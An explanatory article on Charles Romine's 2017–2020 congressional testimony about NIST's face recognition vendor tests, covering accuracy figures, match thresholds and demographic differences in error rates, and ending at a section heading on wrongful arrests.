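# Charles Romine's congressional testimony on facial recognition, AI standards and trustworthiness

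## Who is Charles Romine, and what is NIST's role in testing and standards?

Charles H. Romine is an applied mathematician and former US government science official. From 2011 to 2023 he directed the Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods, tests technology and helps write technical standards. ITL's work includes cybersecurity, artificial intelligence and biometrics, the recognition of people by traits such as a face, a fingerprint or a signature. In 2019 and 2020, as the Department of Homeland Security was extending facial recognition at airports and borders, Romine testified to House committees about how accurate the software was and whether it made more errors for some groups than for others. NIST tested the software but did not sell it or run it at airports.

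### Career

Romine earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a doctorate in applied mathematics at the University of Virginia. NIST said when he became ITL director that he started in 1986 at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where he worked on algorithms for supercomputers for 15 years. He then managed an applied mathematics program at the department's headquarters, and in 2004 he became senior analyst for information technology at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He was also acting director of the office that coordinates federal computing research for most of 2007, according to NITRD's *Charles H Romine*.

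Romine joined NIST in 2009 and took over its Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) on 21 November 2011. The Department of Commerce's *Charles H Romine* reports that the laboratory has nearly 400 employees, about 200 guest researchers and an annual budget of $160 million. Romine's own research had been in supercomputing, and specialists on his staff, including Patrick Grother and Mei Ngan, carried out the face recognition tests he described to Congress. ITL also produced the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI, published in January 2023.

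Later in 2023 Romine became associate director for laboratory programs, in charge of all NIST's laboratories. When the agency's director, Laurie Locascio, left on 28 December 2024, NIST (2025) announced that Romine would serve as acting director. Craig Burkhardt replaced him in January 2025, according to NIST's *Directors of the National Bureau of Standards*. The National Academy of Public Administration, in *Charles Romine*, dates the end of his last NIST post to 2025. NIST's *Minutes of the Wednesday, February 12, 2025 Virtual/Hybrid Meeting* (2025) still list him among the agency's leaders, and S. Shyam Sunder took over the post on 1 June, so Romine probably left it between those dates. NIST announced Sunder's appointment without mentioning when or how Romine had left.

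### An agency that cannot ban anything

NIST describes itself in *Our Leadership Team* as a non-regulatory agency. It cannot ban a product or order another agency to stop using one, and developers do not have to submit software for testing. Its influence comes from helping to write standards and from whatever weight others give its test results and advice.

*Use of Biometric Technologies at the Department of Homeland Security*, Romine's written statement to a House committee in July 2019, traces the legal basis for NIST's standards work to the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 and Circular A-119, a directive from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under these, NIST encourages and coordinates federal agencies' use of voluntary consensus standards in place of government-written ones. A voluntary consensus standard is a technical specification that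 interested parties agree on, usually within a private body, and that nobody has to follow unless a law or contract requires it. NIST also coordinates the agencies' participation in drafting these standards, as well as public and private conformity assessment, which is the checking of products against a standard.

Agencies are to use these standards "whenever practicable and appropriate", which leaves them considerable discretion. Romine gave mostly economic reasons for using them. The government saves the cost of developing its own standards, pays less for what it buys, and draws on expertise found mainly in industry.

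Voluntary standards can become binding in practice when an authority adopts them. The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets the specifications for machine-readable passports, requires some of the biometric standards that an international subcommittee wrote with NIST's technical help. Police forces exchange fingerprints and face images in a data format that ITL developed, which Romine said was used in 160 countries. The international subcommittee has also published standards for testing biometric systems since 2006, many of them based on NIST contributions, and NIST follows them in its face recognition tests.

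At the time of Romine's testimony, NIST was also advising US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) on its face-matching service. It was studying how photo quality and traveler demographics affected the service, and recommending algorithms and settings. It was up to CBP, its parent department and Congress to decide whether to take the recommendations, or to scan travelers' faces at all.

### From two photos to a decision

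In his testimony, Romine distinguished three technologies that people call "facial recognition" in everyday speech. Face detection determines whether an image contains a face. Face analysis estimates attributes such as age, gender or emotion. Face recognition compares a face with other images to establish who the person is. The accuracy figures and demographic findings he presented apply only to face recognition, not to tasks such as estimating a person's age.

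Recognition software first turns each photo into a template, a string of numbers that a neural network computes from the face. Separate, usually much simpler code then compares two templates and produces a similarity score. In *State of the Art in Biometrics*, slides for a NIST symposium, Grother, Ngan and Watson stress that this score is neither a probability nor a "percentage match". Developers choose their own scales for these scores, and no standard governs them.

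A score can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores the same algorithm gives to pairs of different people. Their slides illustrate this with four algorithms that compared two photographs of John Lennon taken several years apart. An algorithm from the company Paravision returned a score of about 0.38, and an older one from NEC returned 0.56. Paravision's lower score was the strong match, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high on its scale. On NEC's scale, about one pair in 500 would score as high as 0.56, which is too many for most purposes, and the slides count that result as a failure.

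To get from a score to an answer, the owner of the system picks a threshold. At or above it the software reports a match, and below it no match. Two kinds of error follow. In a false positive, the software treats photos of two different people as the same person. In a false negative, it fails to match two photos of one person. For a threshold *t*, the two error rates are:

- false positive rate = the share of different-person pairs that score *t* or more
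- false negative rate = the share of same-person pairs that score less than *t*

Raising *t* can only lower the first rate and increase the second. A better algorithm improves the whole trade-off, but changing the threshold can't remove it. So a claim such as "99.5 percent accurate" means little on its own. Grother and his colleagues list what a buyer would have to ask, including the false positive rate at which the vendor measured accuracy and, for a database search, the size of the database. The right threshold depends on the consequences of an error. Romine's example was that access to critical infrastructure carries different risks from access to a phone. NIST can measure the trade-off between the two errors, but choosing the threshold is a policy decision for the system's owner.

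Everything so far describes verification, or one-to-one matching, which checks whether two photos show the same person. Unlocking a phone and comparing a traveler with a passport photo are both verification. Identification, or one-to-many matching, searches a database for anyone who matches. The software compares the new template with every stored one and ranks the results. It may report only candidates above the threshold, or it may give a human investigator a list of the top candidates, however low their scores.

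The chance of a false positive depends heavily on the size of the database. Suppose that a stranger's photo has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, and that each comparison is independent. A search through 3,000 photos then has about a 0.3 percent chance of producing a false positive, while a search through 12 million would produce 12 on average. Real databases don't fit these assumptions exactly, partly because they contain relatives. Grother and his colleagues put Ngan's photo among 12 million mugshots and searched with a photo of Ngan's sister. Ten algorithms placed Ngan at the top of the list, though with a weak score. A strict threshold would have rejected the match, but an investigator reading down a candidate list might not have.

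Lawmakers sometimes confused the two errors. At the February 2020 hearing, which the House Committee on Homeland Security published as *About Face* (2020), Chairman Bennie Thompson asked about the 2 to 3 percent of travelers whom CBP's system "misidentified". John Wagner of CBP replied that the system had failed to match those people to their own photos in the gallery. These were false negatives, which an officer usually resolved by checking the passport. A false positive at the same gate could let an impostor through, and Romine told the committee that in a police search it could lead to a false accusation.

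### How the vendor test works

Most of the numbers in Romine's testimony came from the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), which NIST began in 2000. In that first round, NIST ran every system on the same standardized database so that differences in the results would reflect the software rather than the pictures. The test later became continuous, so developers no longer had to wait for a scheduled round.

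A developer begins by sending NIST an algorithm. Any organization in the world may take part free of charge. Most participants are corporate laboratories, and a few are universities. The algorithms they send may be prototypes that are not yet for sale.

NIST runs the algorithm as a black box. Staff feed in photos and record the scores, errors and time taken, without studying how the software produces its results. This lets developers keep their trade secrets, which presumably helps explain why so many competitors agree to a public comparison.

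The photos are sequestered, meaning developers do not see them. Many come from the working databases of the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. Some are poor portraits, such as webcam pictures from the southern border.

NIST provides no training data and does not let the software adapt to anything it receives during the test. Face recognition algorithms learn from labeled examples, so one that trained on the test photos might do well by memorizing the people in them. Its score would be a poor guide to how it would handle new faces.

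Finally, NIST posts the results on its website, good or bad, with the name of each algorithm and its developer. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* gives an example from early 2026. With the threshold set to allow one false positive per million comparisons, an algorithm from the company Iris ID had a false negative rate of 0.0108 on one set of border photos. It wrongly rejected about one same-person pair in 93, which ranked it 112th of more than 350 algorithms.

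This design allows a fair comparison between algorithms, but it is less useful for predicting how one will perform at a particular airport gate or police department. "We test only the algorithms currently," Romine told the committee. Grother and his colleagues call this technology testing and compare it with two alternatives. Scenario tests put volunteers in front of real cameras in a mock-up of the real setting. They capture how people and equipment interact, but cost and time limit them to hundreds of people. Operational tests observe the live system, where nobody knows for certain which travelers are impostors. Technology tests can cover millions of photos, and anyone can repeat them on the same terms, but they leave out cameras that fail to get a usable picture and officers who overrule the algorithm.

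He also conceded that NIST could not confirm that an algorithm it had tested was the one an agency was using. When asked about the NEC software at CBP, he said CBP and NEC would have to attest to that themselves. This seems a more serious gap than the missing cameras for anyone relying on the test results, since a vendor can submit one version and sell another. NIST has since planned a report on how much the prototypes it tests differ from the products in use, according to Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification, palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST*.

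In August 2023 NIST began replacing the name FRVT in its technical documents, according to its *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality*, and split the program into recognition and analysis, the distinction Romine had drawn. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers one-to-one and one-to-many matching, telling twins apart, and recognizing people in video. The Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers age estimation, photo quality, and the detection of attacks, such as a "morph" that blends two people's faces into one passport photo. The procedures stayed the same. On the main tracks, a developer may submit a new algorithm every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), which the agency has kept updating. The program is still running, and Biometric Update's *Biometric testing* dates its latest one-to-one report to 1 September 2026.

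## What did Romine tell Congress about facial recognition accuracy in 2019?

Romine testified to two House committees in 2019. On 4 June the Oversight Committee asked about facial recognition across the federal government, especially at the FBI. On 10 July the Homeland Security Committee asked about its use at airports, borders and the White House grounds. He told both that the best algorithms had improved dramatically in about five years, while others lagged far behind. Lawmakers remembered and repeated the figure of 99.7 percent.

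Romine had also testified in March 2017, alongside witnesses from the FBI, industry and privacy groups. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Law Enforcement's Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2018) records that the chairman, Jason Chaffetz, opened that hearing by citing an early FBI test. In about one in seven searches, the FBI's system had returned a list of only innocent people, even though the person sought was in the database.

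### The 2018 test

By the July 2019 hearing, Romine had much better results to report in his written statement. In 2018 NIST had tested the accuracy and speed of 127 one-to-many search algorithms from 39 companies and one university. It ran them on 26 million mugshots of 12 million people, which the FBI had provided. The most accurate algorithms failed in about one in 400 searches, or 0.25 percent.

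Most of those failures involved people with facial injuries or people whose first photo was very old (17 years or more for the best algorithm).

Romine credited the improvement to deep convolutional neural networks, which had replaced or supplemented older techniques. He said he had learned this from conversations with vendors, not from examining the software. The photos also helped, because mugshots follow portrait standards that NIST first developed in the late 1990s and are therefore fairly uniform. The one-in-400 figure applies to good photographs and the best software of 2018, and does not measure what newer algorithms can do.

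Romine told Representative Harley Rouda in June that some developers' algorithms were about 60 times less accurate than the best. If he was comparing rates of missed matches, the weakest algorithms failed to find roughly 15 to 18 percent of the people they were searching for. This gap probably mattered more to an agency choosing a product than the accuracy of the best algorithm.

### What 99.7 percent measured

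The figure first came up in an exchange with Representative Paul Gosar, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). Gosar asked how accurately algorithms could match an image against a larger gallery. Romine said the best were about 99.7 percent accurate, but did not say which errors he was counting.

Representative Thomas Massie said that an algorithm can fail by reporting a false match or by missing a real one, and asked which kind of error the 99.7 percent figure referred to. Romine believed it referred to false negatives but wanted to check. The written reply, in NIST's *Questions for Charles H. Romine*, confirmed this. The figure was a "true positive identification rate", which corresponds to a false negative rate of 0.3 percent, and neither number measures false positives.

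Out of 1,000 searches for people who are in the database, the algorithm finds 997 and misses three. The figure doesn't measure what happens in searches for people who are not in the database, where any match is a mistake. Software with no threshold, which always returns the closest face it has, could find 997 people out of 1,000 and still produce a wrong match every time someone searched for a stranger. Massie gave an example of a false positive, in which his younger son could unlock his older brother's phone by furrowing his eyebrows and changing the shape of his mouth.

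Measured accuracy also depends on the length of the candidate list. Kimberly Del Greco of the FBI told the committee that the bureau was installing a new algorithm, chosen with the help of NIST's test, that was 99.12 percent accurate at rank 1 and 99.72 percent at rank 50. A search succeeds at rank 1 only if the right person is first on the list, and at rank 50 if that person is anywhere in the first 50. The longer list includes the person police want slightly more often, but at least 49 of its 50 faces belong to other people, assuming each person appears only once.

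The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already criticized the FBI on this point. Its witness, Gretta Goodwin, said that the bureau had tested its earlier system only with lists of 50 before putting it into use, and had not specified how often the system returned incorrect matches. The 99.7 percent figure also left out incorrect matches, which can put an innocent person under investigation.

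In July, Romine left out most of the qualification. According to the transcript from the House Committee on Homeland Security, Representative Michael McCaul asked how accurate the technology was. Romine began with false negatives, then said that accuracy for the best algorithms could reach 99.7 percent. McCaul called that "pretty good", and Representative Mark Walker later repeated the number and the praise. Romine said it was up to policymakers to judge the number, but added that "it is a high number for me." He did not explain what the number omitted, although he had good reason to, because Massie had pointed out the ambiguity five weeks earlier.

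Representative Katie Hill said that even a 99 percent accurate system would get at least hundreds of people wrong every week at the Atlanta terminal where the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was testing face matching on airline passengers. About 25,000 passengers used the terminal each week, and about 2 percent opted out of face matching. That leaves 24,500 people, so a 1 percent error rate would produce about 245 errors a week, which is consistent with her estimate.

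The figure of 245 makes most sense as a count of missed matches, because nearly all of those passengers are who they say they are. Those 245 people would be sent to an officer with their passports. To estimate how many impostors got through, Hill would have needed to know how many tried and how often the software accepted the wrong face, and an accuracy of "99 percent" doesn't include either number.

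### Amazon and the 28 members of Congress

The most famous false positives discussed at the hearings came from a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), not NIST. In July 2018 the ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare pictures of every member of Congress with a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photos. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members, about 5 percent, with people who had been arrested. One was Representative Jimmy Gomez, who sat on the Oversight Committee and raised the test with the FBI in June 2019. Nearly 40 percent of the false matches were people of color, who then held about a fifth of the seats in Congress.

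In a *New York Times* article in the July hearing record, an Amazon spokeswoman objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold, a similarity score of 80 percent, while Amazon recommended 95 percent to police. The objection is serious because a stricter threshold would have removed at least some of the 28 matches. But a recommended threshold protects nobody if the customer keeps the default. When Gomez asked Del Greco what confidence level the FBI used, she replied that the bureau didn't look at that because its system returned a list of candidates, not a match.

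NIST told the committee that Microsoft had submitted algorithms to its vendor test but Amazon had not. Romine therefore had no results for Amazon's Rekognition, the product that worried lawmakers most. An independent test could have shown how many false matches Rekognition made at each threshold.

The ACLU result and the 99.7 percent figure are compatible. The ACLU counted false positives from one product at a loose match threshold, while Romine's figure was based on missed matches by the best of the algorithms that developers chose to submit.

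### Mugshots, airports and street cameras

Hill also asked Romine how TSA should measure the accuracy of its system. He answered that NIST was "not expert in testing full systems."

At the July hearing, Representative Yvette Clarke said that CBP reported successful matches 98 or 99 percent of the time, but that tests by the Department of Homeland Security's own science directorate put the error rate at around 10 percent once they included failures to capture a usable picture. John Wagner of CBP did not dispute this. He explained that his agency's figure covered only photos of sufficient quality and that it tracked camera problems separately. On those numbers, most of the errors came from failures to capture a usable picture.

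Facial recognition is even harder on live video. Representative Rashida Tlaib described Project Green Light in Detroit, where police had added facial recognition to a camera network covering more than 500 locations, including churches, schools and public housing. She said a NIST report from March 2017 had found accuracy as low as 60 percent on video, and asked Romine whether real-time recognition was ready for police use. He said that was a policy judgment NIST was not prepared to make.

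When Tlaib then asked what the data showed, Romine said accuracy depended heavily on image quality, and that faces that were blurred or turned away from the camera were much harder to match. In July he gave Representative John Katko more examples of the technology's limits: a reference photo 10 or 20 years old, a picture taken through a windshield, and a person walking past without facing the camera.

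That comes close to answering Tlaib's question, since street cameras produce this kind of picture. Romine could have said outright that results from mugshots are a poor guide to accuracy on live video, a technical statement well within NIST's role. He was at least consistent in his caution. He told Representative Ayanna Pressley that NIST did not interpret its data "in terms of red flags", and Representative Robin Kelly that it could only publish results and leave decisions to policymakers. That position left lawmakers to work out for themselves which results applied to which uses.

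### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

Romine told both committees that face identification worked best when humans and machines collaborated. He told Rouda that combining two people or two algorithms gained little over using one, but that a person and an algorithm together did "substantially better than either." This seemed to support officials' standard reply to worries about errors, that a trained person checks the result. Within minutes, Del Greco cited Romine's point to defend the FBI's procedures.

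The evidence came from an experiment that Jonathon Phillips of NIST and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2018. Their 184 participants included 87 trained face specialists and 13 "super-recognizers", who have an exceptional natural talent for faces. The rest were fingerprint examiners and students, who served as controls. Everyone rated 20 deliberately difficult pairs of photos on a seven-point scale for how likely each pair was to show the same person. The specialists could take up to three months and use their usual tools. Four algorithms developed between 2015 and 2017 scored the same pairs.

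The best algorithm performed about as well as the professional examiners. The researchers converted the algorithm's scores to the examiners' rating scale and averaged them with individual examiners' ratings. One examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners combined. This result supports Romine's main claim, but his remark about two people was wrong, or at least oversimplified, because the study found that pooling several examiners' judgments was substantially more accurate than relying on one.

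The experiment was also very different from a police search. Examiners in the study made their judgments without seeing the algorithm's, so the two could correct each other's mistakes. In a police search, the examiner sees only faces that the software has already picked out as similar. Gomez pointed out that, by NIST's own account, people tend to believe computer-generated results, and those without special training have trouble identifying strangers. He asked whether the FBI trained its staff on the algorithms' potential inaccuracies and biases, and Del Greco said no.

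When Representative Clay Higgins asked in July whether the technology was designed to work with trained agents, Romine said NIST was "agnostic" about that. The experiment is a good reason to combine independent judgments, but it doesn't show how often a detective with a list of lookalikes, or an officer at a busy gate, will overrule the computer when it is wrong.

### Unequal errors

At an Oversight Committee hearing on 22 May 2019, the MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini criticized the data behind facial recognition benchmarks. She said one prominent NIST dataset was 75 percent male and 80 percent lighter-skinned, and called it "pale male". Representative John Sarbanes raised this criticism with Romine in June.

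Romine said that NIST releases some data so that developers can check whether their software is ready to submit, and withholds a much larger collection. He conceded that the full collection did not represent the population either, but said it was large enough for NIST to measure differences by race, age and sex.

This answer is reasonable for comparisons between groups. To compare error rates for Black women and white men, you need plenty of photos of each, and it doesn't matter whether their shares match the census. But an overall figure such as 99.7 percent is an average over whoever is in the database, so it can hide a higher error rate in a smaller group. When Katko suggested in July that the number was probably lower for some groups, such as darker-skinned women, Romine agreed.

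Delegate Eleanor Holmes Norton asked Romine about a "prominent study" co-written by an FBI expert. She said it had found that leading algorithms, like those from Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, were less accurate for darker-skinned people, women and people aged 18 to 30. She didn't name the study, and she seems to have merged two lines of research. The FBI co-author and the age group fit *Face Recognition Performance: Role of Demographic Information*, a 2012 paper that the committee placed in the hearing record. It tested face recognition and appeared years before Amazon launched Rekognition. The company names fit audits that Buolamwini and colleagues published in 2018 and 2019, which tested how well software guessed a person's gender, a face analysis task.

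Romine didn't clarify this for Norton. He replied that demographic effects existed and that their size depended on when a study was done and which algorithms it covered. He told Sarbanes that NIST could still detect differences but did not yet know whether they were significant. In July, when Chairman Bennie Thompson pressed him on whether women and people with dark skin were misidentified most, he said yes.

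Romine's most quoted remark came in reply to Katko. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security transcript, he said it was unlikely that there would ever be a point where "every single demographic is identical in performance across the board." Nextgov's *Experts Tell Congress Facial Recognition’s Bias Problem May Be Here to Stay* reported this accurately, but its headline is more pessimistic than his testimony. Identical performance is a very high bar, and he made the remark while arguing that the differences were shrinking as the software improved.

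Whether the differences were shrinking depends on how you measure them. Suppose an algorithm misses 4 percent of one group and 2 percent of another, and a better one misses 0.4 and 0.2 percent. The gap has fallen from 2 percentage points to 0.2, and far fewer people are missed, but members of the first group are still twice as likely to be missed. Romine's argument applies only to the gap, not the ratio.

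Romine repeatedly referred lawmakers to a report on demographic effects that NIST planned to publish in the fall. The report was already late, which NIST blamed on the lapse in government funding from late December 2018 to late January 2019 and on the addition of new datasets and more algorithms to the test. Three full-time employees ran the vendor tests, a fourth maintained the computing infrastructure, and one worked on face biometric standards. When Representative Brenda Lawrence asked whether that was enough, Romine said that NIST had sufficient resources for its existing program, but added that "any research organization can do more with more."

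NIST promised that the report would cover combinations of traits, such as race and sex. NIST would not measure skin tone directly, because skin reflectance is hard to estimate from operational photos and is best recorded with a dedicated instrument when the photo is taken. The report came out that December.

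## What did NIST find about demographic differences, and how did Romine explain it in 2020?

NIST published its delayed demographic report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, on 19 December 2019 as Interagency Report 8280. In it, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) measured how 189 algorithms from 99 developers performed on people of different sexes, ages, and races or countries of birth. They used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, from working databases of the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the FBI. Romine presented the results to the House Homeland Security Committee seven weeks later.

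The photos came from four collections: US mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photos, and photos of travelers entering the country. The border photos are the lowest quality, because officers have to take them quickly and in whatever light is available. Only the mugshot records included people's race. For the other collections, the team used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited the analysis to 24 countries that had seen relatively little long-distance immigration.

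The team also kept each algorithm's threshold the same for everyone, as most working systems do. Grother and colleagues criticized most academic studies for comparing groups at equal false positive rates, which in effect gives each group its own threshold. That method hides differences in false positives, which turned out to be much larger than those in false negatives.

### Comparing two photos

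In one-to-one matching, false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. False negative rates often differed by factors below 3.

If an algorithm wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of different people from one group, it would make 10 false matches in 100,000 such comparisons. It would make 100 for a group with a rate 10 times higher, and 1,000 for a group with a rate 100 times higher.

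One algorithm in the test came close to this example. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, described it in a white paper that the House Committee on Homeland Security printed in its hearing record. The algorithm's false positive rate was 0.01 percent for white men, 0.025 percent for Black men and 0.1 percent for Black women, or about 10, 25 and 100 false matches per 100,000 comparisons. The association stressed that all these rates are very low. Low rates are more reassuring for an office door, which few impostors try to open, than for a search that compares each photo with millions of strangers.

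In the immigration portraits, false positives were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. In the US mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates, and rates were also elevated among Black and Asian people. Women's rates were two to five times higher than men's, and the oldest adults and youngest children had more false positives than middle-aged people.

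Some algorithms from China were an important exception, with low false positive rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. An obvious explanation is that developers train their software mostly on faces from their own region. Romine called this a "possible connection" that needed research. NIST had not tested it. A test would have required training the same algorithm on different mixtures of faces and checking whether the gap in false positive rates changed.

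The false negatives were less consistent. In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest false negative rate, although their false positive rate was elevated. Both would happen if the software tended to give higher scores to any pair of Black faces, because more of those pairs would then pass a single threshold. Grother and colleagues cautioned that the low false negative rate might instead reflect how much time had passed between the photos. In the border photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had more false negatives than others, especially if they were older. The team attributed the difference between the two collections to photo quality. So a Black traveler might be more likely than a white one to be wrongly rejected at a badly lit gate, and also more likely to match a stranger's photo.

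The trade group also raised a real difficulty with the country comparisons in its white paper. One of the most accurate algorithms had a false positive rate of about 1 percent for people born in Somalia but 0.07 percent for people born in neighboring Ethiopia. The group suspected labeling errors or differences in how officials took the photos. That may well explain some of the Somali result, but it is a weaker explanation for the elevated rates among Black and Asian people in the mugshots, because fingerprints support the identities in that collection.

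### Searching a database

NIST said that no earlier study had covered demographic effects in one-to-many searches. Its own three trials of such searches were much narrower than its one-to-one tests, and all used US mugshots of people aged 20 to 40. One gallery held 800,000 white men and 800,000 white women, another held 500,000 Black men and 500,000 Black women, and the third held 800,000 Black men and 800,000 white men. The team searched each gallery for people who were in it and for people who were not.

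They then picked thresholds that gave a chosen false positive rate for white men, and checked the rates those thresholds gave for everyone else. With many algorithms, the rate for Black women was roughly ten times the rate for Black men. But Grother and colleagues named six developers whose algorithms had stable false positive rates: Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks. They called the differences in these algorithms "undetectable". By many measures, NEC's algorithm, NEC-3, was the most accurate they had evaluated.

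Unlike a one-to-one algorithm, a search algorithm can use the database to measure how closely a photo resembles thousands or millions of other people, and it could lower the score of a face that resembles many of them. The six developers' algorithms probably do something like this, since their false positive rates also stayed about the same as the database grew.

Only the differences in false positives were undetectable. Searches for women still generally failed to find the right person more often than searches for men, though there were exceptions.

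### Two readings at the February hearing

According to Ranking Member Mike Rogers, the committee's majority tweeted within hours of the report's release that facial recognition was "even more unreliable and racially biased than we feared". At the hearing on 6 February 2020, Chairman Bennie Thompson said the software had misidentified African American and Asian American faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones, depending on the algorithm. He concluded that some of the technology was not ready for wide use.

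Thompson's numbers fit the false positives in one-to-one matching, but he didn't say that they came from that task or that some of the best search algorithms had no measurable demographic gap. These omissions matter because the airport system that worried him, run by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), searches a gallery of expected passengers.

Rogers concluded the opposite, saying NIST had found no statistically detectable race or gender bias in the algorithms DHS was adopting. In his written statement, he went further and declared that the technology DHS uses is "NOT racially biased". He treated NIST's failure to detect a difference as proof that there was none, and described an algorithm DHS planned to use as one it was already using.

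When Rogers asked Romine to confirm his reading, Romine said that the highest-performing one-to-many algorithms had "undetectable bias". When Thompson then asked about African Americans and Asians, Romine answered that the best one-to-many algorithms had no statistically significant difference, but that one-to-one algorithms had demographic effects for African Americans, Asians and others. He told Representative Elissa Slotkin that most one-to-many algorithms had differences too.

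Romine's reassuring statement covered only a small group of search algorithms. It couldn't be extended to the same companies' one-to-one software. Romine told Representative Donald Payne that many developers in the search test, including some with the best search algorithms, had not entered the one-to-one test.

Romine repeated these limits in almost every answer and refused to confirm that CBP was using a top algorithm. Representative Dan Crenshaw nevertheless said later in the hearing that it had established that CBP was using the best algorithms "with almost no bias whatsoever".

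### Why "not detected" doesn't mean "absent"

Rogers asked Romine what he meant by "undetectable". Romine began to explain, then broke off and said that having absolutely no false positives was "a big challenge", which didn't answer the question.

A test can miss a difference that is small compared with the random variation in its results. Suppose an algorithm returns a wrong person in 3 of every 10,000 searches for one group and 6 of every 10,000 for another. In 10,000 searches for each group, you'd expect 3 errors and 6 errors, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size. In a million searches for each, you'd expect about 300 and 600, a gap chance would almost never produce, so only the larger test would reliably show the difference.

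Romine did not tell the committee how small a difference NIST could have detected. But NIST found roughly tenfold differences in other algorithms in the same trials, so the best algorithms are very unlikely to have had gaps that large for the groups tested. This is good evidence that developers can greatly reduce the problem.

It is much weaker evidence about people who weren't in the trials. Thompson had asked about Asians as well as African Americans, and Romine's answer covered both, but the three galleries contained only Black and white people. For Asian faces, NIST had compared median similarity scores, which were about the same across groups for the best algorithms. Medians describe typical searches, so they can match even when groups differ in the rare, unusually high scores that cause false positives at a strict threshold.

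The trials also left out children and anyone over 40. When Representative Clay Higgins asked about using the technology to protect children at the border, Romine said that one-to-one error rates were higher for children and that NIST had no gallery of such photos to search.

### The system at the airport

John Wagner of CBP argued that NIST's report supported his agency's results, because CBP used an algorithm from one of the best-performing vendors. But he told Rogers that CBP was still running an earlier NEC algorithm. The agency planned to switch to NEC-3 in March.

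The House Committee on Homeland Security transcript attributes to Romine the reply "we are using not the algorithm they tested", made after Higgins pressed him about CBP's software. The speaker was almost certainly Wagner, since NIST ran no border system and "they" must refer to NIST.

An earlier version from the same company might have performed just as well, but nobody at the hearing had evidence that it did. Grother and colleagues had advised owners to know their algorithm and to measure its accuracy on their own photos. Wagner acknowledged that NIST had not tested CBP's particular setup for the report.

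Even if CBP had switched to NEC-3, the test conditions would still have differed from those at the airport. CBP photographs travelers of all ages and nationalities at boarding gates, while the search trials used mugshots of young Black and white Americans. Peter Mina, from the DHS civil rights office, described the department's use as closer to verification, "if I understand the technology correctly", but Romine had described CBP's system as one-to-many. If Mina had been right, NIST's findings would have been much less favorable to CBP, because NIST found the largest demographic differences in verification.

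Wagner said CBP searched a few thousand photos at most, while NIST had searched up to 12 million. The small gallery was a strong point in CBP's favor, but it does not remove a demographic gap. If a search of 3,000 photos has a 0.3 percent chance of a false positive for one group, the chance is about 3 percent for a group with ten times the false positive rate.

Wagner's field data were less informative than they sounded. CBP had used the system on 43.7 million people and caught 252 impostors. The system matched 97 to 98 percent of travelers, and Wagner said the failures had no noticeable demographic pattern. When Slotkin asked how many false positives there had been, he replied, "I am not aware of any."

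That may be nearly true for honest travelers. If the system matched one of them to another passenger, an officer could notice the wrong passport photo on the screen. An impostor who got through would leave no such sign, because the system would record a successful match. CBP caught 252 arrivals, but we can't infer from that how many others it missed.

Impostors also look for passports whose owners resemble them. Grother and colleagues cited a DHS-linked study in which pairing people of the same age, sex and race raised false positive rates about a hundredfold compared with random pairs. An agency worried about impostors needs to know the false positive rate for similar people, measured separately for each group.

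Representative Yvette Clarke returned to the capture failures she had raised in July. An operational test had captured usable images of only 80 percent of travelers, below the expected 97 percent. Wagner agreed with her account. Much of the shortfall came from airlines that went back to checking passengers by hand to speed up boarding.

Clarke also said committee staff had seen passengers, particularly darker-skinned ones, fail to match because of poor lighting or other factors. A few observations don't establish a pattern. But Wagner did not know how many attempts airlines made before sending CBP a picture, so if cameras failed more often on darker skin, CBP's review of its unmatched photos could have missed the difference.

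### Results since 2020

Romine testified on biometrics and privacy again in June 2022, before a House Science subcommittee. By then, NIST was trying to make its demographic results easier to compare, and it published a report on summary measures the next month.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now includes a table, last updated on 5 March 2025, that gives each one-to-one algorithm's best and worst false positive rates. It covers 50 groups, defined by five regions, five age bands and two sexes, and uses a single threshold for each algorithm. Buyers can see whether an algorithm with a good average does badly for a particular group, such as older East African women.

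NIST is also more specific about causes than Romine was in 2020. It attributes many false negatives to poor photography, such as underexposed dark skin, overexposed fair skin, or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall or short person. Better cameras and lighting should help with these. False positives differ between groups even in excellent photos, and NIST says having too few faces from a group in the training data can be a reason. It gives this as a possible cause without measuring how much training data matters.

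NIST warns that the differences grow in search algorithms that work as a series of one-to-one comparisons when the affected group is well represented both in the database and among the people searched. A gallery for a single flight could easily meet that condition, since its passengers often come from the same part of the world.

In *Face Recognition*, a slide deck from June 2026, Grother (2026) wrote that a search with a recent leading algorithm will always succeed if the person is in the database and the photos are recent enough, unaltered and reasonably clear. He still listed demographics among the caveats, along with twins, covered faces and deliberate attacks.

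One of his examples was a one-to-one algorithm that compared men aged 20 to 35 using a single worldwide threshold. It wrongly matched about one in 24,000 pairs of men born in Poland and one in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana, about 15 times the rate. Other algorithms may do better, but more than six years after Romine testified to Congress, some software clearly still had the kind of gap he described.

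### Wrongful arrests

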